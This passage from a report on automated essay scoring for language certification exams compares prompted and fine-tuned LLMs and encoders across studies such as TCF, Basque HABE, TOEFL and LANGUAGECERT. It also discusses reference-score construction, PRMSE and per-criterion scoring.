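Resnick and colleagues object to combining ratings in many settings. They argue that when raters disagree because several judgements are defensible, researchers should compare the machine with one rater at a time and average the results. Certification exams assume instead that an essay's level shouldn't depend on who reads it, which favours a combined reference. But Resnick and colleagues also prove that when a correct answer exists and nobody knows it, no fixed panel size guarantees a correct evaluation of a machine. Comparison with a panel of three can even rank two machines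 in the wrong order when comparison with a single rater ranks them correctly. Reporting agreement with individual raters as well as with the combined score is therefore sensible.

### The TCF study: two raters against many

Wilkens and colleagues show how much the choice of reference matters. They trained eight systems on the 27,683 TCF essays that each had two raters. All eight use CamemBERT, a French encoder, and seven also use 48 computed text features. The best system, which the researchers call soft labelling, passes the encoder's probability for each level and the features to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Exact agreement differed little between the systems, ranging from 0.54 to 0.60.

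The researchers then tested the systems on 961 other essays, which France Éducation international had chosen to match the real mix of candidates as closely as possible. Between 9 and 55 raters had scored each essay. For the human comparison, the researchers drew two of each essay's raters at random.

| Essays | Scorer | Exact agreement | Adjacent agreement | Mean squared error | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
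| 27,683 with two raters | Soft labelling | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| | Raters | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 791 of these, raters two levels apart | Soft labelling | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| | Raters | 0.45 | 0.57 | 1.88 | 0.66 |
| 961 with 9 to 55 raters | Soft labelling | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| | Single rater, first draw | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| | Single rater, second draw | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.89 |

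Humans had clearly higher exact agreement than the machine on the two-rater essays, but on the essays with many raters, the machine did better than single raters on every measure.

The reversal comes mainly from how the researchers built the first reference. When both raters gave an essay the same level, that level became the reference. When they disagreed, the reference was the candidate's overall level, provided at least one rater had given the essay that level. The raters agreed on 51% of the essays, so both automatically match the reference on those. On nearly all the others, only one rater matches it. The raters' average exact agreement with the reference must therefore be about 0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755, and the reported figure is 0.75. Any two raters who agreed with each other on half the essays would get about the same result, however accurate they were.

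With at least nine raters per essay, one person's score has little influence on the reference, so most of this advantage disappears. The machine's results also improved, probably because the reference contained less error. On the two-rater essays where both raters agreed, the machine's exact agreement was 0.66 and its QWK was 0.91, almost the same as on the essays with many raters.

The essays on which the raters differed by two levels need similar care. The machine's squared error there was less than half the raters', but this doesn't necessarily mean that it copes better with difficult essays. If two raters are two levels apart and the reference is one of their scores, one rater is exactly right and the other is wrong by two levels. Their mean squared error is then 2 and their exact agreement with the reference is 0.50, close to the reported figures. A program that always chose the level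 between the two raters' scores would get no essay exactly right, yet its squared error would be about 1, only a little worse than the machine's 0.84.

The results on the 961 essays are much stronger evidence, though the machine's lead in exact agreement is uncertain. The machine is only two percentage points above the higher of the two human figures, 0.59 and 0.65, which differ by six points even though they come from the same procedure. Sampling error alone is about three points in either direction. The machine's advantage in squared error is more convincing. The study doesn't show how the systems would do on new writing tasks. The two-rater essays answer 852 different tasks, and the researchers split them at random rather than by task. They also didn't control which tasks appeared among the 961 essays.

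### Correcting for rater error with PRMSE

Few exam providers can pay for nine ratings per essay. The proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, uses two ratings on some of the essays to estimate how well the machine predicts the true scores. It is defined as

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against the true scores) / (variance of the true scores).

A value of 1 means that the machine predicts the true scores perfectly. A value of 0 means that it does no better than giving every essay the average score. For the machine in the example, the calculation has four steps:

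1. Half of the mean squared difference between the two raters is 0.30/2 = 0.15, the error variance of one rater.
2. The rater's scores have a variance of 0.756, so the true scores have a variance of 0.756 − 0.15 = 0.606.
3. The machine's mean squared error against the rater is 0.31. Subtracting the rater's share leaves 0.31 − 0.15 = 0.16.
4. PRMSE is 1 − 0.16/0.606 = 0.74.

The same calculation without the correction gives 1 − 0.31/0.756 = 0.59. If the raters had been less consistent, with an error variance of 0.30, the other measures would change even with the same machine and essays.

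| | Error variance 0.15 | Error variance 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| QWK, machine with one rater | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| QWK, rater with rater | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| PRMSE of the machine | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| PRMSE of one rater | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With the less consistent raters, the model is just as accurate, but its QWK falls below the usual threshold of 0.70 and it appears to outperform the humans.

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, showed this in a larger simulation, with true scores for 10,000 responses, 200 simulated raters of varying consistency and 25 simulated machines. The correlation between one good machine's scores and the mean of two raters' scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, depending only on the raters. Subtracting machine–human agreement from human–human agreement, as the usual guidelines suggest, still ranked some almost perfect machines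 below mediocre ones. PRMSE ranked the machines correctly, and for the good machine it stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the true value of 0.80.

They recommend at least 1,000 double-rated responses, or about 500 if the raters' scores correlate above 0.65. The 100 essays in the example would be far too few. With 100 responses and inconsistent raters, some estimates in the simulation were around 1.6, although the true PRMSE can't exceed 1.

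The method assumes that rater errors are random, average zero and don't depend on the essay. Real raters can violate all three assumptions. In the TCF study, raters agreed less often on essays that the machines got wrong (63%) than on those that all the machines got right (78%), so some essays seem to be harder for both raters and machines. The subtraction in the third step also requires the machine's errors to be unrelated to the raters'. PRMSE counts the raters' shared preferences as part of the true score, so a machine that has learned those preferences gets a higher PRMSE.

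There is no accepted threshold for PRMSE. Casabianca and colleagues took a machine that scored one writing item in a school English test almost perfectly, altered its scores in several ways and recalculated the students' results on a shortened test. When they stretched the scores until PRMSE fell to 0.68, 98.7% of students kept the performance level human scoring had given them. When they shifted the scores upwards until PRMSE fell to 0.66, only 92.2% did. The PRMSE of a second human rater is a more informative standard than a fixed threshold, and *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) recommends that comparison for generative models. In the example with consistent raters, the machine's PRMSE of 0.74 is just below a rater's 0.75.

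### What beating one rater means

Being closer to the reference than a single rater is a fairly low standard for a machine. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters each scored the same 140 spoken answers. The mean of all 80 had almost no random error, but individual raters' rank correlation with it averaged only 0.57 to 0.62, depending on the criterion. Pairs of raters correlated at just 0.39. The median rater's correlation with the mean was higher, at 0.73, so some poor raters must have pulled the average down. A machine with a correlation of 0.65 would do better than the average rater but worse than more than half of the raters.

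Exams also rarely rely on a single rater. Resnick and colleagues suggest measuring a machine by its rater equivalence, the number of raters whose combined judgement performs as well as the machine does. On the TCF essays that many raters scored, single raters had a mean squared error of about 0.55. If their errors were independent, averaging two raters would reduce this to around 0.3, which is lower than the machine's 0.37. By this rough calculation, the machine would perform better than one rater but worse than the two who used to mark each text.

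Wilkens and colleagues caution against calling their systems superhuman. They use the consensus of human raters as the reference, so any departure from it counts as an error, even where the machine's score might be better. Such a test can show that a machine predicts the consensus more accurately than a single rater does, but not that it scores essays better than the raters do as a group.

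## Choosing between a prompted model and a trained one

An exam provider can automate scoring by prompting an existing LLM or by training a model on essays that raters have already scored. Prompting requires only a rubric and perhaps a few scored essays. Training an encoder usually takes hundreds or thousands of scored essays, although 120 were enough to fine-tune one recent LLM. Trained models have mostly agreed more closely with raters than prompted ones have, but many of the comparisons gave the prompted models little guidance, and nearly all used models that are now outdated.

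### Setting up a prompted model

The prompt contains the rubric, the task, the essay and any scored examples, and it usually also tells the model to act as a trained rater and answer in a set form. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) asked for a whole number from 1 to 6 and a short reason. Each essay should go into a new conversation so that earlier essays can't influence its score.

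Scored examples in the prompt show the model where one level ends and the next begins. In the 2023 Duolingo study by Yancey and colleagues, GPT-4 without examples put most essays at B1 or B2 and did no better than a classifier that used only the number of characters. With one example for each of the eight rating categories, its QWK rose to 0.81, and further examples did not improve it significantly. Duolingo's own feature-based scorer, trained on hundreds of thousands of responses, reached 0.84. A detailed rubric, or an instruction to give reasons before the score, helped GPT-4 considerably without examples but hardly at all with them. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to current models, but they show how much the prompt can change a single model's results.

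The order of score and explanation matters because a generative model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on what comes before. The explanation can therefore affect the score only if it comes first, in which case any mistakes in it can affect the score too. Many recent models reason before they begin the visible answer, which makes the order less important.

The last choice is how to get a score from the model's probabilities, a step known as decoding. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of words, and at temperature 0 the model takes the most probable one. In the earlier example, in which B1 had a probability of 0.55 and B2 had 0.38, the most probable score is B1, or 3. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) instead uses the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities, which here is

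2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.55 + 4 × 0.38 + 5 × 0.02 = 3.37.

An average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, distinguishes a strong B1 text from a weak one. This is useful when an exam combines scores from several texts, but some commercial services don't reveal the probabilities.

### Training an encoder or a generative model

*From Prompting to Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical encoder for essays written for IELTS, an English exam. The encoder takes in the task and the essay together, and two small layers turn its output into a probability for each of the 19 possible scores. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The usual loss for separate levels is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's level. For the essay in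 the example, the loss is −ln 0.38, or 0.97, if the rater gave it a B2, and −ln 0.02, or 3.91, if the rater gave it a C1.

Cross-entropy ignores how far a wrong level is from the right one. When the right answer is B2, probability wrongly placed on A1 adds no more to the loss than the same probability placed on B1. Developers who are concerned about large errors may prefer a model that predicts a single number and is trained with squared error as its loss. With B2 coded as 4, a prediction of 3.37 for a B2 essay gives a loss of (4 − 3.37)², or 0.40. Such a model tends to predict scores near the average when it is uncertain, and its output needs rounding to the exam's scale. The simplest method is to round at the halfway points. The developer can also adjust the boundaries until the rounded scores agree best with raters' scores on a set of essays, which must not include the essays used for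 testing.

A fine-tuned LLM learns to write the rater's score as text. Because LLMs are so large, developers often use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For example, if one layer has a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or 16.8 million, LoRA can add the product of two narrow tables, one 4,096 by 64 and the other 64 by 4,096. Together these contain about 524,000 numbers, about 3% of the original. In *AiAWE*, Gayed (2026) used LoRA with the same width of 64 to train Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to answer with only the score.

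### The Basque C1 study

*Automatic Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation in Basque Language Learning* (Azurmendi, Arregi and Lopez de Lacalle, 2025) tested prompted and trained models on essays from a real certification exam. HABE, the Basque Government's department for language certification, supplied 3,200 handwritten essays from its C1 exam, averaging 334 words each. Its professional evaluators had scored each essay from A (best) to E on five criteria. Text-recognition software had converted the handwriting into digital text with an average character error rate of 3%. The researchers used 2,600 essays for training, 300 for checking during development and 300 for the final test.

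The first experiment compared RoBERTa-EusCrawl, a Basque encoder, with an 8-billion-parameter version of Latxa, a generative model for Basque. A separate version of RoBERTa-EusCrawl was trained for each criterion, while Latxa received three scored examples and no further training.

| Criterion | System | QWK | Weighted F1 | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Encoder | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
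| | Latxa 8B, three examples | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Correctness | Encoder | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| | Latxa 8B, three examples | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Richness | Encoder | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| | Latxa 8B, three examples | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Coherence | Encoder | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| | Latxa 8B, three examples | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Cohesion | Encoder | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| | Latxa 8B, three examples | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.06 |

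The encoder scored higher on every criterion, but the gap on coherence is too small to be meaningful. By a rough calculation, a QWK near 0.1 or 0.2 from 300 essays is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. The encoder still did poorly on every criterion except correctness. Its weighted F1 looks better only because most essays have the same one or two grades.

The second experiment covered only correctness, meaning grammar, vocabulary, spelling and punctuation. The researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Latxa and compared it with the same model without fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

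| System, correctness only | QWK | Weighted F1 | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 70B, fine-tuned | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Latxa 70B, one example | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one example | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5, one example | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The fine-tuned model did far better than all three prompted models, whose results are too close to rank. It also beat the encoder, which scored 0.44. That difference is probably real, although the paper gives no confidence intervals and the researchers didn't tune the encoder's training settings.

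The researchers fine-tuned seven copies of the 8-billion-parameter Latxa model to choose the form of the answer. HABE evaluators had marked the exam. Professional C1 evaluators from two Basque language schools later added short written feedback and lists of errors, which the models also learned to produce.

| Order of output, fine-tuned Latxa 8B | QWK | Weighted F1 | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, feedback, errors | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
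| Score, errors, feedback | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Score only | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Score, feedback | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Errors, score, feedback | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Feedback, score | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Errors, feedback, score | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The models did best when they gave the score before listing errors. This may be because the evaluators listed only the most important errors, so a list generated by a model is an incomplete and sometimes mistaken basis for a score.

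### How fair was the Basque comparison?

The first experiment compared models that differed in both type and the number of essays they received. The encoder was trained on 2,600 essays and the 8-billion-parameter Latxa was given three, so the result shows the value of training rather than an advantage of encoders. After fine-tuning on the same 2,600 essays, this Latxa reached 0.37 to 0.40 on correctness with the best output orders, not clearly different from the encoder's 0.44. The fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model did much better with the same kind of output, so its size probably explains most of its advantage over the 8-billion-parameter model.

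GPT-5 and Claude had a poor chance to learn HABE's standard because they were given only one example, which can't show where five grades begin and end. GPT-4 in the Duolingo study had an example for every category. Azurmendi and colleagues' long prompt left little room for more examples. They also report these models' results only with the score first, the order that had worked best for the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model.

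Text recognition errors probably hurt the prompted models too. If 3% of characters are wrong and the errors fall at random, about one seven-letter word in five contains a mistake, though real recognition errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably lower. The exam's evaluators read the original handwriting and didn't see these errors. A model trained on thousands of these texts can learn to discount recognition errors, but a prompted model may count them as the candidate's spelling errors. GPT-5 quoted many supposed spelling and vocabulary errors, and the researchers suspect that text recognition caused some of them.

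Even so, GPT-5 was good at finding errors. Eight Basque speakers with training in linguistics or philology checked the sentences the models had quoted as faulty. They found a real error in 82% of GPT-5's sentences and 66% of the fine-tuned Latxa's. A model can therefore recognize mistakes well and still fail to identify how many, or which kinds, lower a grade from C to D at HABE. Training on HABE's own scores teaches this directly. Adjusting the average or spread of GPT-5's scores wouldn't have been enough, because GPT-5 also ranked the essays poorly, with a Pearson correlation of only 0.20.

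The researchers had the essays but not the writing tasks, so they left task alignment out of the feedback and error lists. The encoder and the smaller Latxa still scored it, but without the tasks, their scores must have relied on indirect signs such as the formality of the language. We therefore can't tell from the low agreement on this criterion how well either method judges whether an essay fits its task.

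The paper also doesn't report how closely human raters agreed on the scores, or how many evaluators marked each essay. It reports agreement only for the people who checked the quoted errors. They agreed about 96% of the time on whether a sentence was in the essay and about 70% of the time on the harder questions. Without a figure for human agreement on the scores, readers can't tell whether 0.57 is close to what a second evaluator would reach or far below it. All the candidates were taking a C1 exam, so their scores probably vary less than in an exam covering every level, which lowers QWK for both human and machine scoring. The study is good evidence that 2,600 scored essays helped Latxa reproduce HABE's marks, but weaker evidence about how well GPT-5 or Claude could have done.

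### Prompted models on other learner essays

The synthesis of 65 studies by Li and colleagues can't settle the choice between a prompted model and a trained one. It stops at August 2025 and leaves out encoders. The researchers planned to record whether each study had fine-tuned its model, but gave up because the information was often unclear or missing. Most of the QWK figures were above 0.30, and many of the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.80. The researchers didn't calculate an average because some studies published only their best result and others a whole range. One study's figures ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the essays. Agreement tended to be better with detailed rubrics and scored examples, but the researchers didn't test this systematically. Of the 65 studies, 53 used English essays.

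Individual studies with learner essays show that a prompted model can do well in other languages. Aydın, Kışla and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scoring in the era of artificial intelligence*, collected 590 e-mails in which adult learners of Turkish complained about a tour. GPT-4o received a rubric with six criteria but no scored examples. Its total scores, out of 10, had a QWK of 0.72 and a Pearson correlation of 0.73 with those of human raters. The model's average score was 6.2, and the raters' was 6.1.

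Differences between the candidates may explain much of the gap between Turkish and Basque. The Turkish learners ranged from beginners to advanced speakers, and the standard deviations were 2.4 for the human scores and 2.2 for the model's. The difference between model and rater had a standard deviation of 1.7, which gives a mean squared error of about 2.9. If both sets of scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 and the errors stayed the same size, QWK would fall to about 0.36. The errors would probably shrink too in a more uniform group, but perhaps not enough to keep QWK at 0.72. The two scores differed by about 2.5 points or more on 15% of the essays, which is a large error in an exam with a pass mark.

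The Turkish writers were volunteers answering a single task, so the result doesn't show what would happen in an exam with changing tasks and real stakes. Only one of 20 raters scored each essay. About a third of the variation in the difference between human and GPT-4o scores was between raters. If essays were assigned to raters roughly at random, much of this would come from some raters being more severe than others, and GPT-4o would agree better with human scores adjusted for severity. But because no essay had a second rater, Aydın and colleagues couldn't check whether GPT-4o agreed with the first as well as another human would.

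Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, do make that comparison. They had 30 American college students of Chinese each write two stories and two e-mail replies, for a total of 120 texts. Two certified raters of the AP Chinese exam, which American secondary-school students take for college credit, scored the texts from 0 to 6. The ten language models received the official rubrics, scored examples and guidance from one of these raters. For overall scores, five of the models had the following average QWKs across the four tasks.

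| Scorer | Average QWK | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater with the other | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with each rater | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| ChatGPT 4o with each rater | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 with each rater | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI o1 with each rater | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 with each rater | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

On every task, at least one model agreed with one of the raters more closely than the raters agreed with each other. But with ten models, two raters and only 30 essays per task, some of these results would occur by chance. The averages are more informative. Claude's average agreement with the raters equals their average agreement with each other. OpenAI o1, a reasoning model, did worse on average than the older ChatGPT 3.5, so a newer model, or one built for reasoning, isn't necessarily a better rater. An exam provider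 therefore has to test the exact model it means to use, even if another prompted model has done well on similar essays.

### How many scored essays does training need?

Gayed fine-tuned Gemma on 120 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam used for university admission, and tested it on another 360. Its scores reached a QWK of 0.83 with the official scores and were within half a point of them on 91% of the essays. In an earlier study, Gayed and a colleague fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on essays from the same collection and reached 0.78, well ahead of GPT-4 without fine-tuning. However, all 480 essays answered the same two tasks, so the fine-tuned models had the advantage of training on the tasks they were tested on.

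A second study, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), removes this advantage by training the same kind of model on all 480 essays and testing it on 12,100 older TOEFL essays about eight other tasks. These essays have only three published levels: low, medium and high. The model chose the right level for 78% of them, with a QWK of 0.70, and did about equally well on all eight tasks. Calling every essay medium would have been right for 54%. GPT-3 without such training had a QWK of 0.39 on the same essays in 2023, but it was a much weaker model, so training doesn't account for the whole gap.

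Another team fine-tuned GPT models on 3,192 essays from this larger collection and reached 0.81 on other essays written for the same eight tasks. Its models had almost seven times as many training essays as Gayed's, and those essays covered the tasks in the test. The results don't show how much each advantage helped, but they suggest that an exam may need more than a few hundred training essays, or some from each new task, to get the best agreement.

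When scored essays are scarce, a third option is a model built on computed features. Allkivi (2026), in *Towards interpretable models for language proficiency assessment*, trained such models on 600 Estonian exam texts, 150 at each level from A2 to C1. The best models identified the level of about 90% of 120 test texts correctly, and models using some sets of features were still right for about 80% of exam texts from 2010. This is easier than marking an exam. All the main texts had earned at least 60% of the marks at their level, so the models had to recognize which exam a successful candidate had taken rather than separate a pass from a fail. Allkivi also cites several studies in which feature-based models did better than BERT-type classifiers when there were 1,000 texts or fewer.

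Fine-tuned models don't always perform best. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports that in an earlier study of a German-as-a-foreign-language exam at Anadolu University in Turkey, Claude Opus 4 did best among the AI systems, while a fine-tuned Gemma 3 ranked low to middle.

Some of the most impressive results for fine-tuning are unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues report 99% accuracy on 495 IELTS essays for their best system, a fine-tuned Llama model that also retrieves similar scored essays. At that accuracy, about five scores would be wrong, which on a scale from 0 to 9 can't raise the average error above 0.1. But they report an average error of 0.62 of a band, so the accuracy figure must measure something other than exact agreement. The simple encoder had a lower average error, 0.55. Most of the scores for individual criteria came from Gemini 2.5 Pro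 rather than from examiners, so a model trained on them partly learns to imitate Gemini.

### The newest prompted models

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published tests of how well models released in the second half of the year score language learners' exam essays. The closest evidence comes from Rangel and Davalos, who gave 22 models a rubric and no examples and had them score essays by American pupils aged roughly 11 to 16. On the first 50 essays, Claude Fable 5.1 had a QWK of 0.75 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.73, about the same as the 0.745 between human raters on this collection. With only 50 essays, the 95% interval for Fable runs from 0.59 to 0.85, which includes the 0.78 to 0.80 that fine-tuned models reached on the same collection in an earlier study.

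When the 18 models with downloadable weights scored 1,000 essays, none reached an agreement of 0.70. The best, GLM-5.2, reached 0.60, and the median was 0.48. Larger models weren't reliably better, and list prices, which ranged from $0.12 to $7.20 per 1,000 essays, had no clear relation to agreement. At these prices, cost is a weak reason to choose one prompted model over another.

The researchers then used 100 human-scored essays to adjust the machine scores to the raters' scale. They averaged the scores of the three best models, added the logarithm of the essay's length and fitted boundaries between the six score levels. In one run, the formula was

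adjusted score = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average model score) + 1.39 × ln(words).

A 610-word essay that all three models scored 3 comes out at about 3.7. This is between the boundaries of 3.43 and 4.08, so the essay gets a 4. The human score was 5. Across 40 random splits, the method reached an average QWK of 0.76, and with only 25 scored essays it still reached 0.72. On tasks not used to fit the formula, the average was 0.74.

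Much of the agreement came from essay length. With the same 100 essays for calibration, length alone reached a QWK of 0.69, while the average of the three models without length reached 0.62. Calibrating the best single model on 100 essays lowered its QWK from 0.60 to 0.54, because whole-number scores leave few places to put the boundaries. A certification exam could hardly use length this way, because candidates would soon learn to write more. Length would probably also help less, since many exams set narrow word limits, such as 120 to 180 words for the TCF's third task. An exam would need to calibrate without length and test the result on its own essays.

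### Which choice suits which exam

The provider of an established exam with thousands of scored essays and a stable rubric should train a model. The Basque study and the tests on TOEFL essays support this, as do the TCF systems, which were trained on a large collection of essays and came closer than single raters did to a reference score based on many raters. An encoder is a sensible starting point because it is cheap to run and the provider can keep it unchanged, whereas a hosted model may change or be withdrawn. Seven of the 18 models that Rangel and Davalos tested became unavailable on the hosting service before the researchers could measure their costs. A large fine-tuned LLM may agree better with raters, as Latxa did, but larger models don't always perform better. Gayed's 27-billion-parameter Gemma outperformed a 70-billion-parameter Llama that had the same training.

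With a few hundred scored essays, fine-tuning an LLM is worth trying, with a feature-based model as a check.

Developers of a new exam with only a few dozen scored essays have little choice but to start with a prompted LLM. They should include at least one example essay per level in the prompt and try several models. The same applies for a while after an exam's rubric changes, because older scores reflect the previous rubric. Prompting is riskier for languages with less training text, though the Turkish and Chinese results show that it can work in languages other than English.

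A prompted model needs few scored essays to set up, but validating it takes many more. Loukina and colleagues advise collecting 500 to 1,000 double-rated responses, and their advice applies to any machine scorer, whether or not it was trained on the exam's essays. A provider that has collected them can set aside 120 for fine-tuning, as many as Gayed used, and compare the trained model with the prompted one on the rest.

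## Scoring each criterion separately

Some exams, such as LANGUAGECERT's academic writing test, score essays on several criteria. A machine can agree closely with human raters on the total score without measuring any of the criteria separately.

### How one impression can pass for four scores

Suppose a rater scores six essays from 0 to 8 on each of four criteria, while a machine gives each essay one overall score and repeats it for all four. Essay D, from the first section, has weak grammar and better marks on the other three criteria.

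| Essay | Task fulfilment | Grammar | Vocabulary | Organisation | Rater's total | Machine's score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 20 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 24 | 6 |
| F | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 28 | 7 |

The machine's totals match the rater's exactly, and its scores on each criterion correlate well with the rater's: 0.89 for task fulfilment, 0.76 for grammar, 0.93 for vocabulary and 0.91 for organisation. QWK is between 0.76 and 0.91 across the four criteria, above the usual minimum of 0.70. These figures are high because people who write well in one respect tend to write well in the others, so overall quality predicts grammar well across a group of candidates. It does not predict the grammar score of essay D, to which the machine gave a 5 and the rater a 3.

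This matters when the exam gives one criterion extra weight, requires a minimum mark on each, or tells candidates where they are weak.

Two checks would show that the machine does not score each criterion separately. The first is to correlate the rater's grammar scores with each of the machine's four scores. If the machine measures grammar, the correlation should be highest with its grammar score, but here all four correlations are 0.76. The second is to subtract each essay's average from its four scores. For essay D, this leaves +1, −2, 0 and +1 for the rater and four zeros for the machine, because the machine gave the essay the same score on every criterion.

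Random errors in the criterion scores partly cancel when the exam adds them up, so lower agreement on the criteria than on the total isn't a warning sign in itself. *iRULER* (2026), a study of a rubric-based scoring tool, found this pattern on 640 essays by learners of English. The QWK between a prompted LLM's scores and expert scores was 0.68 for the total, 0.52 for content and 0.66 for language use.

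### The LANGUAGECERT validation

Coniam and colleagues tested LANGUAGECERT's scorer, which combines an encoder with hand-built features, on 2,394 candidates. Each candidate described a graph or table in 150 to 200 words and wrote an argumentative essay of about 250 words. The two parts used 22 tasks in total and produced 4,783 usable scripts. The developers preferred this design to a generative model because they thought it was more predictable and easier to explain, and that it needed less data. The Spearman correlations with the exam's final human scores were as follows.

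| | Total | Task fulfilment | Grammar | Vocabulary | Organisation and coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph or table | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Essay | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Coniam and colleagues say the lower figure for organisation fits earlier findings that machines have more trouble with the structure of a whole text than with its language. The Basque encoder was also weakest on coherence. But human raters may also agree less on organisation, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect machine. The study can't show which explanation is right because it has no independent second rating for each script. The provider plans to look at organisation again in a study with several raters per script.

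The high correlation for task fulfilment is harder to interpret. Coniam and colleagues conclude that the machine can infer whether an answer is on topic, but all the inputs they describe come from the candidate's text, not the task. The encoder may have learned which words good answers to particular tasks contain, or task fulfilment may rise and fall with the quality of the language, as in the six essays above. Correlations between the criteria, for both the raters and the machine, would help distinguish these explanations, but Coniam and colleagues don't report them.

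The Rasch analysis provides only weak evidence on whether the machine scores each criterion separately. It compares each score with the one the Rasch model predicts, and a value of 1 means that the scores vary about as much as expected. The value was 0.82 for the machine's scores and 1.18 for the human scores, so the machine's scores were more predictable. This could be because the machine gave similar marks on all four criteria, but its narrower range of scores would have the same effect.

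The paper also compares how often two scores differ enough for a chief examiner to review the script. The machine's score differed this much from the final human score on about 1.5% of scripts, while two human raters normally differ this much on about 10%. The abstract describes the machine's rate as substantially lower, but the paper later explains that the final human scores already include the chief examiner's corrections, whereas the 10% measures disagreement between raters before any correction.

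As a rough calculation, suppose that raters' errors follow a normal distribution, that all raters are equally accurate and severe, and that two of them differ by more than the limit on 10% of scripts. A third rater would then differ by more than the limit from their mean on about 6% of scripts, and from a perfectly accurate score on only 2%. Much of the fall from 10% to 1.5% could therefore come from using a more accurate reference score.

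LANGUAGECERT tested its own system and published the results. The paper doesn't say whether any of the 4,783 scripts were also used for training. Any overlap would inflate the correlations. The paper describes the work as the first of three phases and says it is not a definitive validation. The study shows that the machine reproduces the exam's totals well, but not whether the four criterion scores each provide different information.

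### Why prompted models mark grammar harshly

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared five open-weight models on three collections of essays, without giving the models scored examples. ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 essays by American pupils, each with a single overall score. The other two have criterion scores for essays by learners of English: ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays and six criteria, and DREsS has 8,487 essays and three. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reached a QWK of 0.60 for the overall score. On ELLIPSE, its QWK averaged 0.32 and varied widely between criteria.

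The last column of the table below gives estimates, calculated with the QWK formula, of what agreement would have been if the model's average score had matched the raters'. These estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over two parts of the collection.

| Criterion (scale 1 to 5) | Spread of human scores (SD) | Spread of model scores (SD) | Model's mean minus human mean | QWK | QWK with equal means |
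|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.66 | 0.56 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Syntax | 0.66 | 0.56 | −0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Vocabulary | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.55 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Phraseology | 0.66 | 0.49 | −0.74 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Conventions (spelling, punctuation) | 0.67 | 0.60 | −1.05 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Grammar | 0.69 | 0.54 | −1.04 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The model took about a full point off for grammar and for conventions. Without this harshness, the gap between cohesion and grammar would shrink from 0.37 to about 0.09, so the model ranks essays by grammar nearly as well as by cohesion. The average across the six criteria would rise to about 0.50, still below the 0.54 of Uto's trained encoder and the 0.58 he calculated for a machine as accurate as a single ELLIPSE rater.

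Kucia and colleagues suggest that raters forgive errors of form when the message is clear. They also point out that their prompts didn't mention the writers' age, level or first language, so the model may have applied the standard of an educated native speaker. An exam provider could test this by describing the candidates in the prompt.

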